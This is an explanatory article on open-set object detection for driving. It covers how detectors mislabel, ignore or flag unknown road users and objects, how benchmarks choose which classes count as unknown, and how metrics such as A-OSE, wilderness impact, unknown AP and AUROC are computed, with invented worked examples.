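# Open-set object detection of unknown road users and objects

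## What a detector does with an object outside its classes

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name and a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems and self-driving vehicles use detectors to find other road users. Developers train a detector on images in which annotators have drawn a box around every object from a short list of known classes, typically car, truck, pedestrian, cyclist and a few more. Anything else on the road, such as a deer, a mattress or an electric scooter, is an unknown object. The detector has no name for it because nobody labelled its class in training.

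Open-set object detection aims to find the known classes and also draw boxes around unknown objects, with the label "unknown". A standard detector has no such label, so it either reports an unknown object as a known class or doesn't report it. Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024), in *Open-set object detection*, consider both errors dangerous for self-driving cars. Both result from how a detector produces its boxes and how its developers train it.

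### From image to labelled boxes

A detector starts with far more candidate boxes than there are objects in the image. In a two-stage design such as Faster R-CNN, a first network proposes candidate regions, and a second network classifies each region and adjusts its edges. One-stage designs such as RetinaNet, SSD and the YOLO family skip the proposal step and score a dense grid of preset boxes. Some newer designs use a fixed set of "queries", each of which produces one candidate box.

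For each candidate the network computes one raw number per class, called a logit. As Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection*, describe, a softmax or sigmoid function then turns the logits into scores between 0 and 1. The softmax score of class $c$ with logit $s_c$ is

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(s_c)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)},$$

so all the scores for one box add up to 1 and a class can only gain at the expense of the others. The sigmoid treats every logit separately, and the scores need not add up to anything. Some detectors also compute an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to hold any object at all.

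The detector next discards every box that scores below the operating threshold. Research tests often set this threshold very low. In *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022) found from public source code that earlier work had counted mislabelled unknowns among all boxes scoring 0.05 or more. A vehicle that reacted to every such box would presumably brake far too often, so its threshold has to be higher.

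Several of the surviving boxes usually cover the same object. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats with the next highest. The common class-aware version deletes an overlapping box only if it has the same label as the kept box. Many detectors then keep a fixed number of boxes per image, often 100.

A tester compares the remaining boxes with the boxes that annotators drew, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. A match usually requires an IoU of at least 0.5. This threshold is looser than it sounds, because two boxes of equal size still reach it when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, but a box around only the head and neck of a deer would fail.

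### One deer, three outcomes

Suppose a deer stands in front of a detector with four known classes (car, truck, pedestrian, cyclist) and a background output, which stands for "none of these". As an illustration, let the logits for the best box on the deer be 0.5 for car, 0 for truck, 2 for pedestrian, 3 for cyclist and 2 for background. The softmax converts these to scores of 0.54 for cyclist, 0.20 each for pedestrian and background, and less than 0.05 each for car and truck. With an operating threshold of 0.5, the detector reports a cyclist, which makes the deer a mislabelled unknown.

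If the background logit rises from 2 to 5 and the other logits stay the same, background scores 0.83 and cyclist drops to 0.11. At the threshold of 0.5 no box survives, and the deer is an ignored unknown. At the research threshold of 0.05 the deer is still detected as a cyclist, although background scores more than seven times higher. This happens because evaluation code reads each class score separately and doesn't check which output is highest. It works this way because background tends to outscore the correct class even on objects the detector knows, as *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) explains.

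A higher threshold therefore turns some mislabelled unknowns into ignored ones, because an object disappears from the output once all its boxes score below the threshold. Han, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection*, trained Faster R-CNN on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, and tested it on images that also held objects of other classes. When they raised the threshold from 0.05 to 0.1, the number of unknown objects reported as a known class fell by about a fifth, from 15,118 to 11,941, while accuracy on the known classes fell by only half a point. The detector's average precision for the label "unknown" was zero at both settings because it has no such label.

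The third outcome, a flagged unknown, needs an extra output or an extra rule. One rule, in *Beyond Known Objects* (2026), treats a box with high class confidence as a known object and a box with low class confidence but high objectness as an unknown one. The second deer, with a cyclist score of 0.11 and an objectness of, say, 0.8, would get a box and the label "unknown". *PROB Probabilistic Objectness* (Zohar, 2023) first filters out background with an objectness score, so the classifier then only has to separate known classes from unknown. In *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* (2023), the classifier separates known objects from "other", a class that holds both unknown objects and background, and objectness then helps to tell those two apart. All of these methods depend on objectness being high for objects that nobody labelled.

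A detector can also lose an unknown object in the final selection of boxes. *NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traced unknown objects through its base detector on the first stage of a standard benchmark. For 61% of them, the detector had already produced a well-placed box labelled "unknown", but dropped it in the final selection because background boxes scored higher. This is partly due to the detector's design, in which a single output covers both unknown objects and background, so patches of road and sky compete with unknown objects for places on the final list. Other detectors may lose the object earlier, for instance when no candidate region fits it. Better localisation would not recover the objects dropped in the final selection, because the detector has already localised them.

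More than one of the three outcomes can occur for the same object. A detector with an "unknown" output scores each candidate box separately, so a box around a whole deer may be labelled unknown while a tighter one around its legs and chest is labelled pedestrian. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Proposals*, report that existing open-set detectors frequently give one object contradictory labels like these, and that a small shift of the box can be enough to flip the label. They add that non-maximum suppression does not resolve the conflict. Class-aware suppression cannot, because it only compares boxes with the same label. A tester who checks only whether the deer was flagged as unknown will then record a success, even though the vehicle's planning software also receives a pedestrian detection.

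### Why training produces both errors

Training compares a detector's candidate boxes with the annotators' boxes. A candidate that overlaps a labelled object well enough becomes an example of that class, and the rest become examples of background. If a training image contains a deer and the annotators had no class for deer, every box on the deer becomes a background example, and training lowers its scores just as it does for asphalt. Zhang and colleagues note that boxes on unlabelled objects and boxes on background both have zero IoU with the annotations, so the labels offer no way to tell them apart. This is the main reason detectors ignore plainly visible objects.

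Mislabelling has a different cause. There is no limit to the kinds of object outside the known classes, so no dataset can include examples of everything a detector should reject. Dhamija and colleagues conclude that it is unrealistic to expect a detector to reject objects that its training never sampled. The training objective rewards a high logit on the correct class and low logits on the other known classes, but it does not constrain the logits for a deer if no training image contains one. A softmax score also measures only how much better one class fits than the others. An animal that looks slightly more like a cyclist than like a car, a truck or empty road can therefore receive a high cyclist score without looking much like a cyclist.

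In most of the errors these papers show, the detector labels an unknown object as a known class that resembles it. Miller and colleagues show Faster R-CNN labelling sheep as cow and horse with confidences of 90% to 98%, and Han and colleagues show a zebra labelled as a horse. These detectors had animal classes, but many driving detectors have none, so the examples demonstrate the mechanism without indicating how often a driving detector would label a deer as a cyclist.

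Researchers group classes by what the training data contained. The first three groups come from early work, including *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017), and Dhamija and colleagues added the fourth.

- Known objects belong to the labelled classes. A pedestrian in heavy snow is still a known object, though an unusual view of one, and a detector that misses this pedestrian has made an ordinary error.
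- Known unknowns are things that training did show as examples to ignore, such as grass, trees and sky.
- Unknown unknowns appear nowhere in the training data. Ammar and colleagues give the example of an electric scooter that comes onto the market after the developers have collected their images.
- Mixed unknowns stand unlabelled in training images next to labelled objects, like the deer at the roadside.

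The border between the second and fourth groups varies between papers. Miller and colleagues (2021) count every unlabelled object in the training images as a known unknown and a false detection of one as a closed-set error. They use the term open-set error only for unknown unknowns. Ammar and colleagues distinguish an unlabelled scenario, in which the unknown objects appear in the training images without labels, from an unseen scenario, in which they are absent. They consider the unseen scenario more realistic and point out that the most common benchmark, which trains on PASCAL VOC and tests on the larger photo collection COCO, belongs to the unlabelled one. A driving fleet will meet both kinds of object. Pushchairs and traffic cones are probably somewhere in its training images, with or without labels, and a new type of delivery robot is not. A detector will probably ignore unlabelled objects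 more often than unseen ones, because training has pushed their scores down, but the type of class score it uses also matters.

### How the type of class score matters

Dhamija and colleagues, who were the first to formalise open-set detection and propose a test for it, group detectors by how they score a region. The oldest group, which includes OverFeat, scored only the known classes, and the scores had to add up to 1, so a deer would have to be classified as a car, a truck, a pedestrian or a cyclist. This caused so many false detections that developers abandoned the design, and three groups remain in use.

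Detectors with a background class, such as Faster R-CNN and SSD, add one output for everything that is not of interest, as in the worked example with the deer. The detector can assign a deer's probability to this output, but only to the extent that deer resemble the background in the training data. When they do not, the softmax can assign nearly all of the probability to a known class. In the paper's opening figure, Faster R-CNN, trained on classes that do not include elephants, returns "cow" at 0.96 for an image containing an elephant.

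One-versus-rest detectors, of which RetinaNet is the main modern example, make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. RetinaNet's designers chose this because a region can hold several objects, for example a person on a chair with a cat on their lap. Such a detector can reject a deer by answering "no" for all four classes. But training does not bound the "yes" side of each classifier, so it extends indefinitely into regions of the feature space without training examples, and an unknown object that lands there gets a confident known label. This exposure is called open-space risk. Dhamija and colleagues stress that a background class does not bound it either.

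Objectness-based detectors (the YOLO family) first estimate whether a region holds an object and then score the classes. YOLO's designers presented the first score as the probability that a known object is present, but Dhamija and colleagues found that it is also high for many unknown objects and called it a "generic objectness" score. In a plain YOLO detector, an unknown object such as a deer can therefore pass the objectness filter, and one high class score is then enough to mislabel it. Detectors that flag unknowns rely on the same property to find them. An objectness score learned by classifying regions favours objects like the labelled ones, while one learned from how well a box fits carries over better to dissimilar objects. Inkawhich (2024), in *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World*, combines the two in a detector with a single setting that shifts it from one to the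 other.

In Dhamija and colleagues' tests, the detector with a background class handled unknown objects better than the one-versus-rest and objectness-based detectors, according to Han and colleagues; *YOLOOC* (2024) gives the same ranking. This ranking deserves some caution because the tests used only one detector from each group (Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and YOLOv2), and these differ in much besides their class scores. They are also old designs. The 2020 paper makes a more durable point about evaluation, which is that standard tests count a false detection on an unknown object the same as one on a random texture, and so overestimate how well a detector will do outside the test set.

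### Four tasks with overlapping names

Open-set object detection detects objects of known classes and also finds unknown objects, which it labels "unknown". Out-of-distribution scoring decides which of the boxes a detector has already produced do not belong to a known class, so it can correct the label on a deer detected as something else but cannot find a deer the detector missed. Open-world object detection is open-set detection in which annotators later label some of the unknown classes and the detector learns them in stages without forgetting the old ones. A text-prompted, or open-vocabulary, detector looks for the classes a user names in text.

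Papers use "open-set" and "open-world" inconsistently. Hosoya and colleagues found two meanings of "open-set": early studies wanted detectors to find known objects without interference from unknown ones, and later studies wanted them to detect the unknown objects as well. *LV-OSD* (2026) uses the term for detectors that receive text or image prompts. According to *CountGD++* (2025), a paper on counting objects in images, "open-world" originally described systems that mark unfamiliar objects as unknown and learn them afterwards, but some recent work applies it to prompted detectors, which need the name of the unfamiliar class in advance. *VL-SAM-v3* (2026) describes a further variant, "open-ended" detection, in which a vision-language model generates the candidate names from the image.

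A tester can check whether the detector was given the word "deer" before the test. If it was, deer was one of the classes it was looking for, and the score doesn't measure whether it would have flagged a deer without being given the word.

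## Deciding which road objects count as unknown

Counting how often a detector ignores or mislabels unknown objects requires deciding which objects are unknown. Research groups decide differently even when they start from the same recordings. In one split of nuScenes, a driving dataset of camera images and laser scans, *Towards Camera Open-set 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2024) treats car, pedestrian and bicycle as known classes and eight others, including barriers and construction vehicles, as unknown. *SalienDet* (2023) uses the related image set nuImages and treats only car and pedestrian as known, so trucks and buses are among its unknown objects. *UOD* (2024) treats debris, pushable objects, barriers, traffic cones and animals as unknown. A detector that labels a truck "car" has mislabelled an unknown object under the *SalienDet* split, but the same error is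 only a confusion between two known classes if the detector was trained on the ten classes of the official nuScenes detection task, which include trucks.

### Whether training images contain the object

An evaluator first chooses between two scenarios that Ammar and colleagues describe. If electric scooters are the unknown class, the unseen scenario has no scooters in the training images, while in the unlabelled scenario scooters appear in the training images but have no labels.

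Unlabelled scooters count as background in training, and the loss pushes down most strongly on the object classes they score highest for. *Addressing Open-set Object Detection for Autonomous Driving perception* (Bunel, Guériau and colleagues, 2024) describes how Faster R-CNN trains its classifier on 512 sampled boxes per image, about a quarter of them on labelled objects and the rest background. When one of these background boxes falls on an unlabelled scooter, its loss is $-\log p_{\text{background}}$. Gradient descent on this loss raises the background logit in proportion to $1 - p_{\text{background}}$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to that class's own score.

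If the scooter starts with the scores from the earlier deer example, 0.54 for cyclist and 0.20 each for pedestrian and background, training raises the background score in proportion to 0.80 and lowers the cyclist and pedestrian scores in proportion to 0.54 and 0.20. Cyclist, the class that fits the scooter best, is therefore lowered the most. After enough such images, background usually scores highest, and the scooter becomes an ignored unknown. A detector trained on images without scooters has had no such correction, so the same test image can produce a different error depending only on the training images.

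Ammar and colleagues prefer the unseen scenario, but the unlabelled one is also reasonable, since any recording of real streets contains many unlabelled objects, and a developer with a short class list will train on images that contain them. The choice also affects how methods compare. Ammar and colleagues found that methods that guess labels for unlabelled objects during training (pseudo-labelling) do relatively better in the unlabelled scenario, where the training images contain unknown objects.

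Miller and colleagues give a procedure that turns any labelled dataset into an unseen test:

1. Divide the labelled classes into known classes and held-out classes.
2. Delete every image that contains an object of a held-out class from the training and validation sets. Deleting only the labels would leave the objects in the images as background.
3. Make a second test set with the same deletion. Accuracy on this set approximates how the detector performs when it meets only known classes.
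4. Run the detector on the original test set, where the held-out objects still have their labels. Any box that matches a held-out object at an IoU of at least 0.5 and carries a known label is an open-set error.

Deleting images that contain held-out classes can also remove many examples of known classes. If "handbag" is a known class and "person" is held out, removing every image with a person removes most of the handbags. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend that the share of training examples each known class keeps be at least the share of classes that stay known. In their version of COCO, 50 of the 80 classes are known, so each known class should keep at least 62.5% of its examples. They add that this isn't always possible when many classes are related.

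Hosoya and colleagues split a dataset of 400 traffic-sign classes by grouping signs that tend to appear in the same images. They treated the largest group, of 230 classes, as known and held out the other two, of 55 and 115. Few images contain signs from more than one group, so deleting the images with held-out signs loses less data. The split also imitates training a detector in one region and using it in another. For their animal and vehicle tests, they deleted only the labels and acknowledged that training might then treat the unlabelled objects as background. One paper can contain both scenarios, so a reader has to check each test separately.

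Even careful deletion removes only the classes that annotators labelled, so other objects stay in the training background. Pretraining images may also have included the "unknown" class. Unknown objects can also enter when developers tune the detector. Hosoya and colleagues note that two of the methods they compared need validation images with examples of unknown objects, which one may regard as leakage. *Beyond Known Objects* trains its objectness module on a few hundred images with labelled unknown objects. Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, need no unknown examples to set their threshold, because they choose it so that, for instance, 95% of known objects still pass. Where tuning does use unknown objects, they should at least come from different classes than those in the test.

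### What counts as an object

Suppose a detector labels four things in one image "unknown": a mattress in the lane, a shopping bag in a pedestrian's hand, the wheel of a parked truck and a length of kerb. If the annotators labelled only the mattress, one of the four boxes counts as correct. If they also labelled the bag, two do. If they labelled wheels and kerbs too, all four do, but the detector has probably missed dozens of other wheels and kerbs in the same street.

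Ammar and colleagues raise the same difficulty for trees, buildings, body parts and clothes, and Bunel and colleagues ask whether anyone wants a box around every wheel nut on a car. The choice of what to label greatly affects the number of unknown objects in a test set. *Beyond Known Objects* relabelled an existing test set, COCO-Mixed, counting every foreground object outside the 80 COCO classes as unknown. The number of labelled unknowns rose from 433 in 897 images to 1,853 in 890, or from about 0.5 to 2 per image. The old labels had missed some traffic cones, so a detector that correctly flagged one would have been marked wrong. The paper also removed images such as bowls of soup, where it was unclear whether the pieces of vegetable were separate objects.

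Hosoya and colleagues trace the problem to the definition of the task. They separate two older meanings of "open-set": OSOD-I, in which the detector only has to find known objects, and OSOD-II, in which it also has to find every unknown object of any class. They add OSOD-III, in which the detector has to find known objects and only those unknown objects that belong to the same super-class, such as unfamiliar animals when the known classes are animals.

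OSOD-II has been called ill-posed, although most recent research uses it. It takes its definition of "unknown" from image classification, where a program decides whether a whole image belongs to a known class. Defining "unknown" as "anything else" works there because the image is already given. A detector first has to decide which parts of the image deserve a box, and "anything else" covers a car's tyres, mirrors and headlights as well as the car itself.

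OSOD-III fixes the set of super-classes but allows unknown classes within them. With animals as the super-class, a detector should box an unfamiliar animal but not an unfamiliar chair. Testers can therefore tell which boxes are correct and compute average precision for unknown objects. Hosoya and colleagues also expect detectors to find these unknown objects more easily, because they resemble known objects in the same super-class. Their results support this only in part. The best average precision for unknown objects was about 42 out of 100 for animals, but 19 for vehicles and 10 for traffic signs.

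They admit that the choice of super-class is arbitrary, and a ready-made class hierarchy can be a poor match for road scenes. The animal list, for example, contains teddy bears. Their vehicle test uses 24 classes from Open Images, a large photo collection, with six known at a time. When the six are bicycle, golf cart, van, taxi, aeroplane and motorcycle, the unknown vehicles include wheelchairs and Segways, which matter to a driver, but also submarines and rockets.

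Debris is a harder case because it can fall outside every super-class. If a detector's known classes are car, truck, pedestrian and cyclist, its super-classes are vehicles and people, and a mattress belongs to neither. Ammar and colleagues extend Hosoya and colleagues' idea to several super-classes in one dataset, as in their road benchmark OpenImagesRoad, but they count every detection outside those super-classes as false, so a detector that flagged the mattress would lose precision.

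One remedy is to make debris its own super-class. *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2025) treats "unknown animal" and "unknown debris" as separate outputs, because a vehicle should yield to an animal and drive around debris. nuScenes groups debris with traffic cones and barriers under "movable object", so a detector trained on cones already has a related known class. This solves the scoring problem, because the tester can list debris among the targets. But it gives the detector little help, because debris such as a mattress doesn't look like a traffic cone. *Generalized Few-Shot 3D Object Detection of LiDAR Point Cloud for Autonomous Driving* (2023) dropped both animal and debris from its classes to learn, because such categories do not collect objects of the same shape and characteristics. Restricting unknown objects to vehicles and animals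 would produce a cleaner score by leaving out much of what a driver worries about.

Some tests use point labels instead of boxes around objects. *DriveOSS* (2026), a benchmark for laser scans, assigns each point to one of 19 known classes or to a single outlier class. Testers therefore don't have to decide whether a wheel needs its own box, but someone still has to decide which points are outliers.

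### Whether the object matters to driving

Bunel and colleagues replace the hierarchy of classes with a list of properties. They start from what the usual driving classes have in common and call something an object of interest if at least one of these holds:

- It is an agent, meaning that its path results from its own decisions, as with a pedestrian, a driven car or a deer.
- It is an obstacle, meaning that it lies within the drivable area, the space where the vehicle can operate.
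- It gives information about traffic rules, as a sign or a traffic light does.

All objects of interest form a single super-class. Objects in it that belong to no known class are unknown objects, and anything outside it is background. A ball on a balcony is background, but it becomes an unknown object if it rolls across the road. A construction cone is an object of interest because it informs drivers and probably also stands in someone's path.

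This settles most doubtful cases. A standing tree is background, but one that has fallen across the lane is an obstacle. A wheel on a truck is already covered by the truck's box, but a loose wheel on the motorway needs its own. A bag in a pedestrian's hand is background until the pedestrian drops it in the road. A kerb is harder to classify because it is the edge of the drivable area, and it seems better to leave it to the software that finds that edge.

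The drawback is that a class name no longer decides the label, so annotators have to judge each object in each image using a map of the drivable area. The size of that area affects which objects count as obstacles. Bunel and colleagues define it as the space where the vehicle can operate, but when they compute it from labelled pixels they include pavements and open terrain, since other agents move there. A litter bin on the pavement therefore counts as an obstacle, although the written definition would make it background. The definition also ignores how dangerous an obstacle is, so an empty plastic bag counts as much as a concrete block. CODA, a dataset of rare objects on real roads, adds criteria of risk and novelty.

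Bunel and colleagues defend a narrow definition because they consider precision more important than recall for a camera-based detector. They argue that other sensors can detect an object the camera missed, whereas many irrelevant boxes make the detector's output unreliable for planning. This argument holds only if the vehicle has other sensors that do detect the object. A driver-assistance system with one camera has no such backup, so its evaluator has more reason to use a broad definition.

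### A worked class split

nuScenes suits a worked example because its annotators labelled 23 categories, of which the official detection task uses only some, merged into ten classes. Nine categories remain: animals, personal mobility devices (small electric or self-propelled vehicles such as scooters), pushchairs, wheelchairs, debris, pushable objects, bicycle racks, police vehicles and ambulances. Kösel and colleagues likewise take rare nuScenes classes as their unknown objects. These objects were really in the scene, unlike those that *UOD* copies from nuScenes into recordings from another dataset, KITTI. Kösel and colleagues point out that a pasted object casts no gap in the laser scan behind it and can have the wrong brightness, and a detector could use either clue.

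The table gives one defensible set of decisions. "Set aside" means that a box on the object counts neither for nor against the detector.

| Decision | What it excludes from the unknown objects | How to score an "unknown" box there |
|---|---|---|
| The ten official detection classes are known | Cars, trucks, buses, trailers, construction vehicles, pedestrians, motorcycles, bicycles, traffic cones, barriers | Error on a known object |
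| An unknown object must have a label in the dataset | Trees, kerbs, buildings, wheels on vehicles, carried bags | False detection |
| A variant of a known class is not unknown | Police vehicles, ambulances | Set aside |
| A collection of objects is not one object | Bicycle racks | Set aside |
| An unknown object must be an agent or stand on the carriageway | Bins and debris off the road, parked scooters on the pavement | Set aside |
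| Training images must not show any unknown category | No test objects, but every training image that contains one of the six remaining categories | Does not apply |

Some rows of the table are debatable. Keeping all ten classes known makes the list of unknown objects shorter than in *SalienDet*, but few developers would train a driving detector without truck labels, so a test that withholds them would match few real detectors. Setting aside police vehicles avoids penalising a detector for calling a police car a car. By Bunel and colleagues' definition, a bin behind the kerb is background and a box on it is a false detection. The table is more lenient because "unknown" correctly describes the bin, even if the vehicle does not need to detect it. A tester should also check a sample of the supposed false detections by hand, because annotators easily overlook objects, as the traffic cones missing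 from COCO-Mixed show.

The last row needs the most care. It has to cover bins on the pavement too, although the test sets them aside, because training suppresses a bin there as effectively as one in the lane. Neighbouring frames in nuScenes' continuous drives show the same object, so removing the whole drive is safer than removing a single frame. With ten known and six held-out classes, the rule of Miller and colleagues requires each known class to keep at least 10/16, or 62.5%, of its training examples. Removing pushable objects is the most likely to break this rule. *SalienDet* lists 5,491 training examples of debris and pushable objects combined in nuImages. If removing them takes out too many known examples, the tester can leave them in the training images without labels and report them as an unlabelled test, separate from an unseen test on the other categories.

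*SalienDet* excluded animals because the dataset contains very few and drivers rarely meet them, but that rarity is also why a detector has no class for them. It is better to keep them and report counts. If a test set holds ten animals and the detector flags five, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 81%, so reporting only "50%" would suggest too much precision.

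## Counting mislabelled, ignored and flagged objects

A tester with a list of the unknown objects can count how many the detector mislabelled, flagged or ignored. Papers seldom report these counts, and instead report metrics derived from them. The choice of metric can determine which of two detectors looks better.

### Matching boxes to objects

The tester starts with the boxes the vehicle would receive, which are those left after applying the operating threshold, removing duplicates and limiting the number of boxes per image. The tester then counts in five steps.

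1. Go through the boxes with a known label from the highest score down. A box is correct if it overlaps a known object of its class with an IoU of at least 0.5 and no earlier box has claimed that object.
2. Drop every remaining box on an object that the tester has set aside, such as the bicycle racks in the nuScenes split.
3. Compare the remaining boxes that have a known label with the unknown objects. If one of them overlaps an unknown object with an IoU of at least 0.5, that object is mislabelled.
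4. Go through the boxes labelled "unknown" from the highest score down, with at most one box per object. An unknown object that gets such a box is flagged.
5. Count the unknown objects with neither kind of box as ignored.

Any remaining box counts as a false detection. In the formulas below, $M$, $F$ and $I$ are the numbers of mislabelled, flagged and ignored objects, and $N_U = M + F + I$ is the total number of labelled unknown objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division but calls the mislabelled objects "misclassified" and the ignored ones "dismissed".

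The steps leave two cases open. In the first, an object has both a known label and an "unknown" label. It would be included in two of the three counts, which would then no longer add up to $N_U$. Hosoya and colleagues often saw such pairs of boxes in the output of the detectors they tested. Figures from Zhang and colleagues suggest how common the conflict is. They traced 15,704 unknown objects through a detector with an "unknown" output, and only about 60 of the objects (0.4%) had a known label on every candidate box. Yet their finished detector reported unknown objects as a known class 4,376 times on the same test, so nearly all of these wrong labels must have fallen on objects that had also received an "unknown" box at some stage. The cautious rule is to count an object with both labels in the final output as mislabelled, since the vehicle receives the false label, and to state how many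 such objects there were.

The other case is a loose box. A "cyclist" box around the front half of a deer may have an IoU of 0.4 with the deer. By the rules above, the deer counts as ignored and the box counts as an ordinary false detection, although the vehicle gets much the same wrong information as it would from a tighter box. A second count with a lower IoU threshold, such as 0.3, shows how many of the ignored objects had a loose box on them.

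### An invented test

The rest of this section uses an invented example. A test set holds 400 known objects and 100 labelled unknown objects. The detector finds 320 of the known objects and also outputs 80 false boxes with known labels. Of the unknown objects, it mislabels 35, flags 15 and ignores 50. It outputs 60 "unknown" boxes in all, so 45 of them match no unknown object. No object has more than one box.

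### Numbers for mislabelled objects

Absolute open-set error (A-OSE) is the number of unknown objects that the detector reports as a known class, so here

$$\text{A-OSE} = M = 35.$$

A-OSE grows with the size of the test set. Montoya and colleagues therefore propose the normalised open-set error (nOSE), which divides it by the number of labelled unknown objects:

$$\text{nOSE} = \frac{M}{N_U} = \frac{35}{100} = 0.35.$$

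Wilderness impact (WI) relates the same errors to the known classes. It compares the detector's precision with and without the boxes on unknown objects. Without them, precision is $P_K = TP_K/(TP_K + FP_K)$, where $TP_K$ is the number of correct known detections and $FP_K$ the number of false ones. With them, the denominator grows by A-OSE and precision falls to $P_{K \cup U}$. Dividing the first by the second cancels $TP_K$ and leaves

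$$\text{WI} = \frac{P_K}{P_{K \cup U}} - 1 = \frac{\text{A-OSE}}{TP_K + FP_K} = \frac{35}{320 + 80} = 0.0875.$$

The 400 in the denominator is a number of boxes that happens to equal the number of known objects. Precision falls from $320/400 = 0.80$ to $320/435 = 0.736$, and the ratio of the two, $0.80/0.736 = 1.087$, confirms the result.

WI can improve when precision on known classes falls, because false known boxes increase its denominator. If the detector output 380 false known boxes instead of 80, its precision on known classes would drop from 0.80 to 0.46, but WI would improve to $35/700 = 0.05$. WI also depends on the ratio of unknown to known objects in the test set. It has no meaning on images without known objects, so Montoya and colleagues leave it out of their benchmark.

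A-OSE, nOSE and WI don't change when a detector flags an unknown object it previously ignored. In *Knowing the Unknown* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adding one part to the detector raised the share of unknown objects it flagged from 45.4% to 50.4%, while A-OSE stayed at 6,264 and WI at 0.0460. A detector can get a perfect score on all three metrics by ignoring every unknown object.

### Numbers for flagged objects

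Unknown recall is the share of labelled unknown objects that the detector flags:

$$R_U = \frac{F}{N_U} = \frac{15}{100} = 0.15.$$

The other 85 objects lower recall equally, whether the detector called them cyclists or gave them no box. Papers also differ in how closely a box must fit the object. Montoya and colleagues use an IoU threshold of 0.5, while *Beyond Known Objects* averages recall over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives lower values for the same boxes.

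Unknown precision is the share of "unknown" boxes that match a labelled unknown object. With $B_U$ for the number of "unknown" boxes,

$$P_U = \frac{F}{B_U} = \frac{15}{60} = 0.25.$$

Unknown objects that the detector mislabels or ignores do not affect its precision for the "unknown" class, so a detector that flags one object correctly and outputs no other "unknown" box has a precision of 1.

Unknown average precision (unknown AP) combines the two. The tester sorts the "unknown" boxes by score and works down the list, recording precision and recall after each box. Unknown AP is the area under the resulting curve. Montoya and colleagues compute it as

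$$AP_U = \sum_n (r_{n+1} - r_n)\, \max_{\tilde r \ge r_{n+1}} p(\tilde r),$$

where $r_n$ are the successive recall values and $p(\tilde r)$ is the precision at recall $\tilde r$. Each step in recall is weighted by the best precision the detector reaches at that recall or beyond.

The example doesn't give the order of the 60 boxes by score, but the counts still limit unknown AP. If the 15 correct boxes have the highest scores, precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.15, and unknown AP is 0.15. If all 45 false boxes come first, the highest precision is 0.25, at the last box, and unknown AP is $0.15 \times 0.25 = 0.0375$. The same three counts therefore allow a fourfold range of unknown AP, depending on how the scores order the boxes. A low operating threshold can also affect unknown AP, because it lengthens the list and can extend the curve to higher recall.

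Hosoya and colleagues argue for unknown AP because A-OSE and WI measure only one kind of error and hold for only one threshold. Han and colleagues' detector, OpenDet, had led earlier comparisons on A-OSE and WI, but in Hosoya and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar animals it reached an unknown AP of only 33.0 out of 100. FCOS, an ordinary detector, reached 41.8 without any special training by flagging a box when its two highest class scores were too close together.

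### Numbers that accept an approximate label

A detector can have an unknown AP of zero because it finds nothing, or because it finds every unknown object and gives each a known label. Ammar and colleagues propose two more metrics to distinguish these cases.

Class-agnostic AP treats every box and every labelled object, known or unknown, as one class and then computes average precision as usual. It measures whether the detector puts boxes on objects, so a deer labelled "cyclist" raises it as much as a deer labelled "unknown". If none of the false boxes in the example touches any object, then $320 + 35 + 15 = 370$ of 500 objects have a box, and the detector outputs $320 + 80 + 35 + 60 = 495$ boxes. Recall is 0.74 and precision is 0.75, so class-agnostic AP lies between about 0.55 and 0.74.

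In super-class AP, a box is correct if its IoU with an unknown object is above 0.5 and its label is either "unknown" or a known class from the object's super-class, such as "car" for an unfamiliar delivery vehicle. An object given a known label from another super-class counts as missed. Ammar and colleagues compute this metric only on images in which every labelled object is unknown.

In the example, suppose that the 100 unknown objects are in images of their own, where the detector's only boxes are the 35 mislabelled ones and the 60 "unknown" ones. Suppose also that 24 of the 35 wrong labels are vehicle classes on unusual vehicles, and that the other 11 are on animals and debris, which have super-classes of their own. The tester then accepts the 24 vehicle boxes and the 15 correct "unknown" boxes, or 39 in total. Super-class AP lies between 0.16 and 0.39, while unknown AP is at most 0.15.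 Whether it is good to accept the 24 extra boxes depends on the vehicle's planning software. Driving around a street sweeper as if it were a truck is probably harmless, but the same rule would accept "car" for a tram, which cannot swerve.

Unknown AP and class-agnostic AP can rank detectors in opposite orders. On Ammar and colleagues' road images with only unknown objects, OpenDet had an unknown AP of 45.4 against 9.0 for their own detector, but a class-agnostic AP of 32.5 against 56.4. They attribute OpenDet's drop to double detections, where an object gets both a known and an unknown label. Class-agnostic AP treats all boxes as one class, so the second box on an object counts as a false detection, while unknown AP leaves out the box with the known label.

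### AUROC and FPR95

Papers on out-of-distribution scoring use two metrics from binary classification. The methods give each box a second score, which should be high for boxes on known objects and low for all others. In the usual benchmark, the detector runs on one set of images from the dataset with the known classes and another set chosen to contain no known object. The benchmark counts every box on the first set as right and every box on the second as wrong, regardless of where the boxes are.

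For any threshold on the second score, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of boxes from the first set that pass, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of boxes from the second set that pass. AUROC is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random box from the first set scores higher than a random box from the second, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. FPR95 is the FPR at the threshold that lets 95% of the first set pass, and lower is better.

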